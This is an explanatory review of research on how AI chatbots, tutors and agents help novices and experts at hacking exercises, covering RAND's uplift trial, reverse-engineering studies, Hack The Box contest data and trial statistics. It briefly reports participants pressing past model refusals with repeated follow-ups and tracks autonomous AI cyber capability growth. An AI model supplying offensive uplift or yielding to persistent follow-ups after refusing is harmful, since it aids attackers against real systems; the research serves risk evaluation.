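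Neither survey measures learning, and people's impressions of AI help can be only loosely related to how much it helped them. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of security tests from Meta, people attempted hacking challenges with and without a language model. Of the inexperienced participants, 71% said they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model, as did 54% of the highly skilled ones. Yet participants who had worked faster with it rated its help only slightly higher, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.19.

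### One novice and an agent

A beginner can also start with an AI agent that runs the tools itself, instead of a tutor that holds back answers. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a study of one undergraduate who did this for almost a year. The student had about six years' experience running and engineering computer systems, but had taken only one university security course and had never entered a CTF. The agent, Cybersecurity AI, is an open-source system that connects a language model to standard penetration-testing tools. It ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024 and 2025.

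After practising on easier exercises, the student tried five from a recent Austrian national contest. Schachner and Wachter compared the results with online survey responses from 29 people who had tried the contest exercises.

| Exercise | Student solved it? | Student's hours | Others' average hours | Student's attempts | Others' average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed (beginner) | Yes | 7 | 1.8 | 19 | 4.4 |
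| Cyber-Gateway (easy) | Yes | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Nokia (easy) | Yes | 1 | 2.3 | 5 | 2.7 |
| KDF_Dream (medium) | No | 10 | 3.3 | 20 | 2.3 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag (hard) | Yes | 4 | 7.7 | 10 | 5.0 |

Four out of five is impressive for a first-time competitor, and the student was faster than average on two exercises. But the averages are unreliable because they rest on respondents' memories of how long they took, and only four respondents gave a result for each of the last two exercises. The results also don't compare people who use AI with people who don't, since only 31% of the respondents said they had no experience of using AI in their work.

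Schachner and Wachter note that the student tried more strategies than others did and spent less time on each, and they suggest that agents could help beginners learn strategy. But an agent making many quick, poor guesses could produce the same numbers. Time per attempt is the total time divided by the number of attempts, so failing often makes the student look faster. On the exercise the student never solved, 20 attempts in 10 hours came to half an hour each, which was faster than average.

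The student said that hacking had seemed like something for an elite, with no obvious place to begin, and that the agent made it manageable by laying out possible approaches and breaking them into steps. By the end, the student reported being able to do beginner exercises alone, but thought that advanced techniques might still require help. The student also reported relying on the agent more after getting stuck repeatedly, and worried about learning little when following its suggestions uncritically.

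The account is thoughtful, but the student wrote the paper with the supervisor of the thesis it is based on. The study didn't test what the student could do without the agent. It shows that an experienced IT worker can get started this way, but not whether someone without that background could.

### The nearest controlled trials

A search of recent preprints found no controlled trial of an AI tutor in security. Tompkins and colleagues call for controlled studies. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), which analyses data from a hacking contest, says it is unclear even how language models affect people's performance at security tasks. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people who worked with a language model got better at detecting intrusions and reported learning a lot, but this is defensive work and the learning was again self-reported.

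Programming is the closest subject to offensive security with better evidence, since students in both fields write code, run it and debug it. A trial at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) compared a purpose-built tutor called Iris with ChatGPT and with no AI. *Less stress, better scores, same learning* (Bassner et al., 2026) reports that stress fell and scores improved, but students didn't learn more. TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* argues that a well-designed tutor can support students without replacing their effort. Completing a CTF exercise is the same sort of measure as the scores in the trial, so even if SENSAI had clearly raised completion rates, students might have learned no more.

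Unrestricted chatbots can make learning worse. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who did programming tasks with ChatGPT and 26 who did them without AI. On one task, the students without AI took 11.4 minutes, compared with 5.9 for the ChatGPT group, but they remembered more. Right after the session, 85% of them could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. Two days later, 4% of them couldn't recall any line, compared with 41% of the ChatGPT group. The two groups forgot at the same rate, which suggests that the students using ChatGPT had taken in less at first. However, remembering a line of code is only a small part of knowing how to program.

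How people use the AI seems to matter as well. In Shen and Tamkin's trial with software engineers, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, those who left the coding entirely to the AI finished fastest but scored 39% on the quiz, against about 65% for people working without AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the trial in which access to AI modestly raised unaided test scores. In it, 211 undergraduates studied a technical topic and wrote an essay about it, some with access to AI. Most of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly to get explanations, and only 9% had it do the work for them. Those 9% submitted better essays at first, but lost that advantage when they wrote another essay unaided.

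The students in that experiment used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, the model SENSAI used in 2025, and it had no instructions to act as a tutor. An ordinary chatbot can evidently help people learn if they use it to understand the material. Telling the chatbot to withhold answers may still protect students who wouldn't use it that way. In the school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues, where unrestricted GPT-4 lowered later exam scores, a third group used a version that gave hints instead of solutions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that this group did 127% better in practice than students without AI, and that its exam scores were not detectably lower than theirs. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but they didn't raise exam scores above those of students without AI.

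Newer tutors may do better than any of these. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, to human or AI tutors, and found equivalent gains. The AI tutors planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems as well as answering questions. The Arizona State students' preference for human assistants may therefore no longer hold. But GRE questions have a known format and a single right answer, whereas much of the difficulty in hacking is working out what the problem is.

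A proper trial of AI tutors in security courses would be feasible, though teachers are reluctant to deny some students help in a course that counts towards their degree. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoided this problem in a Python course for 1,047 high-school students in Taipei by giving everyone a tutor and randomly varying how it worked. The students then took a final exam in person, with no digital devices. This design can show which version of the tutor teaches best, but not whether any version is better than no tutor. A trial at Arizona State could replace the exam with the recorded sessions in which students must now solve some exercises again without SENSAI.

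## How much did chatbots help people attempt a whole attack?

The chatbots of 2025 seem to have helped beginners get started on an attack, but it is unclear whether they helped anyone finish one. The main evidence is a randomised trial that Aguirre and colleagues ran at RAND, a non-profit research institute, between September 2025 and January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned the trial to find out how much AI helps attackers less skilled than expert hackers.

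This trial had a comparison group, unlike the Arizona State study of SENSAI. Only half of the 157 participants could use AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so they still had to carry out the attack themselves.

Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average, which leaves the AI and chance as the main explanations for any difference between them. (For the hacking test in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Meta gave 62 employees an hour without the model and then an hour with it, so practice could explain some of any improvement.)

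The exercises were CTF challenges on network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They included three complete attack chains of varying difficulty. Each chain had a series of questions, so RAND could see how far people got even if they didn't finish.

RAND reports results for novices and for "technical" participants. According to Sperisen and colleagues, the technical group included people with some cybersecurity background, and participants had eight hours to work on the harder challenges. "Technical" here therefore describes people with much less skill than a professional attacker.

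| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster with AI | 1.4 times faster with AI |

The differences in completing whole chains and in speed were generally not statistically significant. The clearest finding, in the middle row, is that any help the chatbots gave was not enough for an ordinary participant to complete a harder chain in the time allowed.

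If the speed figures are ratios of average times, a novice who would have needed five and a half hours without AI needed only two and a half with it. But the figures cover only people who finished, and AI can change who finishes. Suppose two able novices finish without AI in 3 and 5 hours, an average of 4. With AI, two similar novices finish in 2 and 3 hours, and a weaker one who would otherwise have failed finishes in 7. The average is still 4 hours, so AI appears to save no time even though it helped all three. The true speed-up could therefore be larger than 2.2, but with so few finishers it could also be much smaller.

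### Why a gain of 18 points can be inconclusive

A gap is usually called statistically significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time when AI makes no difference. In a trial this small, the results of very few people can produce an 18-point gap, so it could still be due to chance.

If RAND had equal numbers of novices and technical participants, there would be about 39 people in each of four groups: novices with AI, novices without it, and technical participants with and without it. If 12 of the 39 novices without AI (31%) and 19 of the 39 with it (49%) finished the easiest chain, the gap would be 18 percentage points, or seven people.

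The standard error measures how much that gap would typically vary if RAND repeated the trial with new participants:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates and n is the number of people in each group. With these numbers the standard error is 10.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, so it runs from about −3 to +39 points.

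The interval includes zero, so the result isn't significant, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect. A true gain of 36 points, which would mean AI had more than doubled the novices' completion rate, would fit these data about as well as a true gain of zero. If two more novices had finished with AI, the gap would have been significant by this method.

The answer also depends on how many people finish without AI. The same gap of seven people gives different results at different starting rates:

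| Finished without AI | Finished with AI | Gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 39 | 8 of 39 | 18 points | 4 to 32 points |
| 12 of 39 | 19 of 39 | 18 points | −3 to 39 points |
| 30 of 39 | 37 of 39 | 18 points | 3 to 33 points |

Success rates vary most by chance when about half of people succeed, and least when nearly everyone fails or succeeds. So if RAND's 18-point gain was not statistically significant, more than a handful of novices probably finished the easiest attack chain without AI.

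### How large a trial would need to be

Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If AI truly raised completion from 31% to 49%, a trial with 39 people per group would have about 38% power, so it would miss the effect more often than it found it. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, which requires roughly this many people in each group:

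n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from combining the 5% significance threshold with 80% power. The calculation gives about 113 people per group, or 450 participants across both skill tiers, nearly three times as many as RAND had.

A significant result from a small trial can also exaggerate the true effect. With 39 people per group, the gap has to reach about 21 points to be significant, so if the true gain is 18 points, every significant result will exaggerate it.

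It is even harder to show that novices gained more than technical participants. Their gains differed by 13 points, but that difference is subject to the margins of error of both gains. If completion rates in the technical group were also in the middle of the range, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −17 to +43 points. RAND would have needed about 430 people in each of the four groups, or more than 1,700 in total, to detect a true difference of 13 points with 80% power.

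Few uplift trials are close to that size. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. The 16 trials they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

Researchers also have to guess before the trial begins what share of people will succeed without AI, and the guess can be badly wrong. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 novices for eight weeks of laboratory work. They planned for 90% power, expecting about 19% of those with only the internet to finish the core tasks, and 40% of those with AI. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and only 5 of 76 people finished without AI and 4 of 77 with it. With a 6.6% completion rate without AI, the trial had about 36% power to detect a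 doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

Almost nobody finished RAND's harder chains, so they had the same problem. If AI had tripled novices' success rate on one of those chains from 2% to 6%, RAND could have expected roughly one finisher among 39 people without AI and two among 39 with it, a difference that no statistical test could distinguish from chance.

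An inconclusive trial can still rule out very large effects. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all their tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect on the chance of success or even slightly reduced it, but it probably didn't triple it. Someone deciding whether to release a model can learn more from this range than from the words "not significant".

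*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting such ranges and describing evidence by degrees, such as "suggestive" or "strong". It also recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5%, instead of 5%, for new claims that AI affects people's performance, because early false alarms could set bad precedents in a young field.

Three chains and two skill tiers give six comparisons of completion rates. If AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% significance level. The stricter threshold would lower that chance, but it would raise the number of people needed in the novice example from 113 per group to about 190. With the same budget, researchers would miss more real effects, which may be more dangerous than false alarms in a trial about helping attackers.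 Larger trials would reduce both risks, though at considerable cost.

### Help at the start of the chain

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, where AI helps at every step.

The distinction matters because a chain is only as easy as its hardest step. Imagine a chain of three steps, where each percentage is the share of people reaching a step who get past it. The share who finish is the product of the three. The numbers are invented:

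| Chain and type of help | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chain, no AI | 50% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Easy chain, AI helps at the start | 80% | 75% | 80% | 48% |
| Easy chain, AI helps throughout | 58% | 88% | 94% | 48% |
| Hard chain, no AI | 50% | 75% | 2% | 0.75% |
| Hard chain, AI helps at the start | 80% | 75% | 2% | 1.2% |

Help with the first step alone raises completion of the easy chain by 18 points but of the hard chain by less than half a point, because nearly everyone still fails at the hard chain's last step. Onboarding uplift could therefore produce the pattern RAND found, with a visible gain on the easiest chain and almost none on the others.

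The second and third rows also end at the same completion rate, although AI did different things in each. Completion rates alone don't show whether AI helped with onboarding or execution, so researchers need to record progress at each step. Even then, the later steps are hard to interpret. If AI gets weaker novices past the first step, the people who reach the second step will be less able on average than those who got there without AI. They may do no better on the second step than the comparison group, even if AI is helping them.

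Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in the laboratory. More people in the AI group started the tasks, and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, even though it did no better at finishing the core sequence. A group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead, so the 21 steps aren't independent pieces of evidence. Still, the result suggests that a trial that counts only finished attacks or experiments can miss real help.

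Helping beginners get started is also a large part of a hacking tutor's purpose. Some Arizona State students asked SENSAI how to begin an exercise, and the undergraduate who tried the Austrian contest exercises valued the AI agent for the same kind of help.

The chatbots in RAND's trial had no tutoring instructions, so any help they gave beginners in getting started came from ordinary models answering ordinary questions. Such help is useful in teaching, but RAND sees a risk in giving it to would-be attackers. It recommends that AI companies avoid enabling new would-be attackers while they continue to develop advanced cyber capabilities.

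Researchers could take the chatbot away after the first few questions and see who keeps making progress. This would help show how much of the onboarding was skill, which a novice keeps without the chatbot, and how much was motivation. Someone who was simply given the first answer and felt encouraged by it may get stuck at the next obstacle.

Some of the motivation may also have come from participants knowing that they had the AI, since researchers can't hide this from them. People who have a chatbot may persist because they expect it to work, and people who don't may give up sooner because they think they are at a disadvantage. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers can treat this effect as an error to remove or as a realistic part of using AI. The second view seems better for a study of attackers, since a real criminal would also know they had a chatbot.

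RAND advises companies to keep patching known vulnerabilities and to prepare for more persistent attackers. It also recommends that future tests focus on bottlenecks, the steps where a little more help would quickly produce more successful attacks. In the invented hard chain, the bottleneck is the last step. If a better model raised success there from 2% to 10%, five times as many people would finish. Onboarding would then matter more too, because the extra people AI got past the first step would have a realistic chance of finishing.

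### How much refusals got in the way

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least one question. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-ups, which is roughly 16 people, or a fifth of everyone who had AI. RAND reports that refusals made participants less efficient.

The trial measured how much these models helped people with safeguards on. Without refusals, the gains might have been larger, but how much larger is hard to estimate because refusals weren't random. Someone who gets further into an attack probably asks more specific questions and is refused more often, so people who were refused may even have done better than those who weren't. A cleaner design would add a third group using the same models without safeguards.

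Biology researchers have tested models with different safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied novices using models with safeguards, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted. Results from trials with different safeguards aren't directly comparable, even when the models are similar.

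Safeguards can also change during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that while the researcher's team was planning a cybersecurity study, a model began refusing far more often, though its name hadn't changed, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If this happens halfway through a trial, early and late participants are effectively using different products. The comparison between groups may still be fair if everyone works over the same period, but the result applies to a mixture of models that nobody can use again.

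The participants who met refusals were attacking practice systems with permission, so students working on similar exercises can expect the same interruptions.

### Real attackers, longer study and newer models

Researchers can't recruit criminals and watch them work as they normally would, so they study students, professionals and other volunteers, who have different incentives. A volunteer who fails after eight hours loses very little, while a criminal may have money at stake and can try again the next day.

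More motivated people would probably succeed more often both with and without AI, so higher motivation could either raise or lower the uplift. A determined attacker would persist long enough to benefit from help that a volunteer never reached. But if part of the onboarding uplift came from encouragement, a determined attacker would need it less. AI may make the most difference to people who are curious about hacking and would otherwise have given up early.

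Eight hours is also very short compared with the months someone might spend learning. People get better at using AI with practice, and one interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete beginners might show little uplift at first but succeed after six months of learning to use it. RAND's participants may well not have gotten all the help the AI could give. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them. But people without AI also learn over six months, so the gap between the groups could narrow.

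Three attack chains can't represent every kind of attack either. Another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one path doesn't rule it out on the others. In biology, the type of task seems to have mattered a lot. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI did not raise the share of novices who completed the core laboratory sequence (5.2% with AI and 6.6% without). But in Zhang and colleagues' study of computer-based biology problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

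Hacking also happens at a computer, but unlike answering a set of questions, it requires an attacker to act on a system, see what happens and adapt over many steps. RAND's exercises were easier than a real intrusion in one important way, because nobody was watching for an attacker or trying to shut one out. An 18-point gain on a practice machine therefore needn't translate into the same gain against a company with a competent security team.

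The result will also go out of date quickly. One interviewee complained that people confuse two questions about such trials: how well people can use today's AI for a task, and how well they will do a few years after a model's release, once they are much better at using it. RAND's trial measured only the first, for chatbots available in 2025. Researchers can rerun an automated test on a new model in an afternoon, but to repeat this trial they would have to recruit another 157 people. RAND published its results in May 2026. Its later retest found that AI agents on the market by then could solve every challenge.

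## Do novices or experts gain more?

RAND's trial found hints that AI helps novices more than technically skilled people. Aguirre and colleagues note that this would fit the "skill-levelling" seen in other research, where AI helps weaker performers most because it supplies what they lack. But experts could instead gain more, because they know what to ask for, can tell when the answer is wrong and can take over when the AI gets stuck.

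Research on other kinds of work supports both ideas. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI improved the work of the weaker half of a group of business consultants by about 43% and that of the stronger half by 17%. In the same experiment, according to *Verified, not generated* (2026), consultants who used AI on a task it was bad at were less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it, which suggests that users need to know when to ignore the AI.

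If AI mainly helps novices, many people who can't hack today will be able to carry out basic attacks, and defenders should prepare for more attackers. If it mainly helps experts, there will be about as many capable attackers as before, but each will get more done.

The two hypotheses also have different implications for trainees. Under skill-levelling, a beginner with AI could soon do work that used to take years of practice, and employers would struggle to tell beginners from experienced practitioners. If there is an expert advantage instead, beginners need to learn a good deal of security before AI is much use to them.

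### Reverse engineering with and without AI

Reverse engineers usually work without a program's source code, the version programmers write and read, because companies often ship only machine code. Malware analysts and people looking for weaknesses to exploit both do this work.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct comparison of skill levels in security. The researchers recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts, and wrote two practice programs of about 450 lines each: a server that takes commands over a network and an encrypted file manager. Each participant worked on both programs, using AI on only one, chosen at random.

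Participants read the programs in a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into rough source code. On the AI-assisted program, they could right-click on a function (a self-contained block of code) and have a language model summarise it, rename it or check it for vulnerabilities. They could also ask questions in a chat box. The default model was GPT-4o, and the alternatives were other OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models of the same period.

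Participants had to explain in writing how someone could get the flag, and two researchers scored each explanation out of 8. Dividing the score by the minutes spent gave an "understanding rate". Someone who earned 4 points in 80 minutes, for example, would have a rate of 0.05.

The novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 with AI, which Basque and colleagues report as a 98% improvement, presumably from unrounded figures. The novices' rate was then statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The experts' rate also rose slightly with AI, but not significantly.

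This is decent evidence for skill-levelling, though weaker than it first looks. As in RAND's trial, the groups were so small that a sizeable gap could go undetected, and the results don't prove that novices gained more than experts. A rate can also rise because people stop sooner, even if they understand no more.

The "novices" reported an average of two years' experience of reverse engineering, compared with six for the experts, and the researchers mainly recruited people who had already used language models for this work. The novices probably knew much more than a student in the first week of the Arizona State course.

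Results also varied widely around the average. Among the AI-assisted attempts, novices had five of the ten best rates and experts had the other five, but nine of the ten worst belonged to novices. So AI seems to have brought some novices up to expert level while others remained far below it. The bottom ten asked the AI slightly more questions than the top ten (37 on average, compared with 29). They also asked about the same function more often and relied on the AI more for long functions, where it was less useful.

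### What the AI knew and what it made up

The AI was best at recognising standard algorithms, such as common ways to encode or encrypt data. On the 13 functions that contained one, it suggested an accurate name 85% of the time, compared with 66% for humans. On the other 37 functions, the AI was accurate 57% of the time and humans 65%, a difference that was not significant. This roughly fits skill-levelling, because an experienced analyst already recognises many standard algorithms, while a novice may have to look them up.

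Experts with AI saved time on some of these standard functions. But they spent longer than experts without AI on two functions specific to the practice programs, and their overall rate barely changed.

Participants who named more parts of the program themselves tended to understand it better, but participants whose programs had more AI-generated names didn't. People who already understand a program find it easier to name its parts, so this doesn't prove that naming teaches anything. Still, the result gives trainees some reason to use the AI's summary and then choose the names themselves.

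The AI's worst mistakes were suggesting vulnerabilities that didn't exist. Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow, a common memory error, that the AI had suggested. They spent far longer than average on the functions where the AI had flagged one. Participants who asked the AI for vulnerabilities also tended to score lower on understanding, although people who were already confused may have been more likely to ask.

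In the paper, 20 of the 96 written explanations contained some misunderstanding, but half of those came from people working without AI. Only the three invented vulnerabilities clearly came from the AI. EURECOM's plain-language summary of the research greatly overstates how common this problem was, claiming that AI suggestions sent participants after false leads in about 20% of sessions.

### Hack The Box's comparison of teams

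Some reports of a large hacking contest suggest the opposite, that elite teams gain most. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* (March 2026) covers NeuroGrid, a three-day CTF the company ran in November 2025. It compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges.

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate ÷ human teams' | AI teams' speed ÷ human teams' |
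|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The AI teams' speed advantage grew with rank, but their advantage in solving challenges shrank by almost half. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box says in its press release that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) specifies that the comparison was with similar human-only teams.

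These figures are weak evidence of what AI would do for a given team. The company didn't assign AI to teams at random, so those that entered with agents may have differed from the others in skill, money or determination. It also ranked teams by their results in the contest itself, so a team of mediocre hackers with an excellent agent could count as "elite".

The elite figures may also be based on very few teams. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, it compared six AI teams with about 48 human ones.

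The advantage in solve rates shrinks partly because no team can solve more than 100% of the challenges. If a human team solves 60%, an AI team can solve at most 1.67 times as many.

The growing speed advantage could also result from how the company timed solutions. An agent can work on many challenges at once, while a small human team has to leave some for later. If the company timed solutions from the start of the contest, a human team that began a challenge on the second day would look very slow at it. This would affect strong human teams most, because they are the ones still solving challenges on the last day. The report doesn't specify when timing began.

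Hack The Box also sells security training, and its recommendations include budgeting for AI-assisted training and investing more in skills. The company benefits if readers conclude that AI helps only well-trained staff, though that doesn't make its numbers wrong. Its documents also describe one of the main results, a 27% solve rate for AI teams and 16% for human ones, inconsistently. The report's cover compares teams that completed at least one challenge, while the press release attributes the 16% to "top human-only teams".

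A later report, Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* (August 2026), adds data from a different contest, for corporate security teams. Only 54 teams had registered an account for an AI agent, but they included 17 of the top 25. Hack The Box acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents made those teams better. The agent accounts earned just 4.6% of all points, and about half were inactive. However, these figures don't include AI help in cases where a person got an answer from a chatbot and submitted it personally.

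The same report shows that teams got faster. The median solution came 26 hours into the 2024 contest and about 14 hours into the 2026 one. But the challenges and the competitors also changed, so the improvement can't all be credited to AI. The rest of the report's argument about skill levels repeats the NeuroGrid results, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

### How both patterns can hold

Task difficulty explains part of the disagreement. In NeuroGrid, AI teams' advantage in solve rates rose from 2.4 times on very easy challenges to 3.89 times on medium ones, then fell to 2.97 times on hard ones. People can do the easiest tasks without help. On the hardest ones, the AI may fail too, and then only an expert can succeed. AI narrows the gap between novices and experts most on the tasks in between, which it can do and novices can't. As models improve, that middle range includes harder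 tasks.

The benefit also depends on whether the user can tell when the AI is wrong. In most CTFs, the platform rejects a false flag immediately, so a novice loses little by trying one. An invented vulnerability is much harder to rule out. The reverse-engineering participants had to check the vulnerabilities the AI suggested by reading code, because the rules didn't let them run the programs. With the usual testing tools, the AI might have misled novices less, and experts might also have gained more.

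But experts don't always check an AI's suggestions. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants in a live university CTF who could use an assistant running Claude models. Even people who knew a lot about security and AI typically ran the commands it suggested straight away. Participants reviewed and rejected fewer than 1% of its suggested commands. The person who wrote the challenges read some of the conversations and thought experts did better mainly because they told the AI more, including their hypotheses and relevant error messages, while novices followed bad ideas into dead ends.

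Skill with AI may also partly substitute for skill in security. Among participants who reported little security knowledge, 64% of those with a lot of AI experience got intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with little AI experience solved one challenge or none. However, Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges people had solved with AI, so the participants with a lot of AI experience had also practised hacking.

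In the reverse-engineering study, by contrast, experience with language models made no clear difference. This may be because participants mostly clicked buttons that sent prompts written by the researchers, while those in the CTF had to write their own. If so, a well-designed interface can partly make up for a user's inexperience with language models.

The choice of measure can reverse the answer. In NeuroGrid, weaker teams had the larger advantage in solving challenges, while elite teams had the larger advantage in speed. Someone who already succeeds most of the time has little room to improve except by working faster or attacking more targets. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI would help already competent attackers get into a system, starting from a 60% success rate. They consistently said this high starting point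 limited how much AI could add.

### Advising and acting

Whether novices or experts gain more might depend on whether the AI gives advice or does the work itself. *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), a guide to research on AI at work, argues that AI advisers help novices most because they pass on expertise, while AI agents help experts most because someone has to direct and check them.

Its main evidence for agents is Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic found that people who knew the subject of their task succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors. By a strict measure, about 15% of sessions rated as novice succeeded, compared with 28–33% of the others.

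These figures measure how often people succeed with an agent, not how much they gain from it. If the novices would have succeeded 1% of the time without the agent and the experts 25%, the novices gained more. The expertise ratings also came from how people behaved during the session, including how often they corrected the agent, so a session that was going well may have made its user look more expert.

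In security, agents have so far done more for novices than the guide's argument predicts. Sperisen and colleagues found that agents could solve RAND's challenges for users with no security expertise. In *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), nine newer models analysed the two reverse-engineering programs alone, and three understood both about as well as the ten best human performers on each. Those three took about 11 minutes, while the people averaged 75 minutes on one program and 47 on the other. A novice who can hand the whole task to such a model doesn't need to ask good questions along the way.

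However, all of these exercises have a fixed goal and a solution to find. A real attacker has to choose a target, decide what is worth taking and judge whether anyone has noticed. An expert's judgement probably matters more in a real attack than in a CTF.

Expertise can still matter in a CTF when the agent gets stuck. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, the best agent scored enough on its own to come second. Its developers then gave it occasional help on the five challenges it had failed, and it solved two more, enough for first place. On one of those two, it had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, and it succeeded after a person told it to read the code instead. The developers knew by then which challenges to work on and had extra time, so first place overstates how well they did a little. But a few hints from an expert clearly helped, and a novice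 might not have known what to suggest.

### When a small gain matters more

For training, it makes sense to ask which students improve most. For security, the size of someone's improvement matters less than the harm it leads to, which depends on how often they attack and what they can damage:

expected harm = attackers × attacks per person × success rate × damage per success

With invented numbers for one year:

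| Attackers | What AI changes | Successful attacks | Damage per success | Added damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices, 5 attacks each | Success rises from 1% to 3% | 50 → 150 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| 10 experts, 5 attacks each | Success rises from 60% to 66% | 30 → 33 | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| 10 experts, success rate stays at 60% | Each makes 7 attacks instead of 5 | 30 → 42 | $500,000 | $6 million |

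AI triples the novices' success rate and raises the experts' by only a tenth, yet the experts' gain adds more than seven times as much damage. Greater speed adds even more damage. An uplift trial that measured only success rates would show no uplift in the last row, although it is the most harmful of the three.

The third row assumes that experts attack more often when each attack takes less time. That may not be true of criminals who spend most of their time on other things, such as negotiating ransoms or moving money. The ranking also depends on how many novices there are. With these numbers, 7,500 novices would add as much damage as the experts' higher success rate, and 30,000 would add as much as their extra speed. Nobody knows how many people would take up hacking if AI made it easy, so novices could plausibly be the larger problem.

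The two groups aren't entirely separate, either. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to depend on malicious code that better programmers had written. An expert who uses AI to write such code faster can still pass it on, so a gain measured in one expert can also help thousands of others.

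## What changes when AI can solve the exercises itself?

By late 2026, AI agents can do all the work in most practice exercises and in attacks on some simulated company networks, rather than just helping an expert write attack code faster. A student can therefore submit a flag without attempting the exercise, and someone who only wants to break into a system may not need to learn how.

### How researchers test AI on its own

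In the simplest test, an agent attempts the kind of CTF exercise that students get. It works on a practice machine until it submits the flag or reaches a fixed limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators run each task several times and count how often the agent finds the flag.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which commissioned RAND's trial, turns these counts into a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes with a given reliability. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

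In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about an hour and a half in a year. Two models tested that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat the trend by so much that AISI could no longer estimate their horizons precisely. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit.

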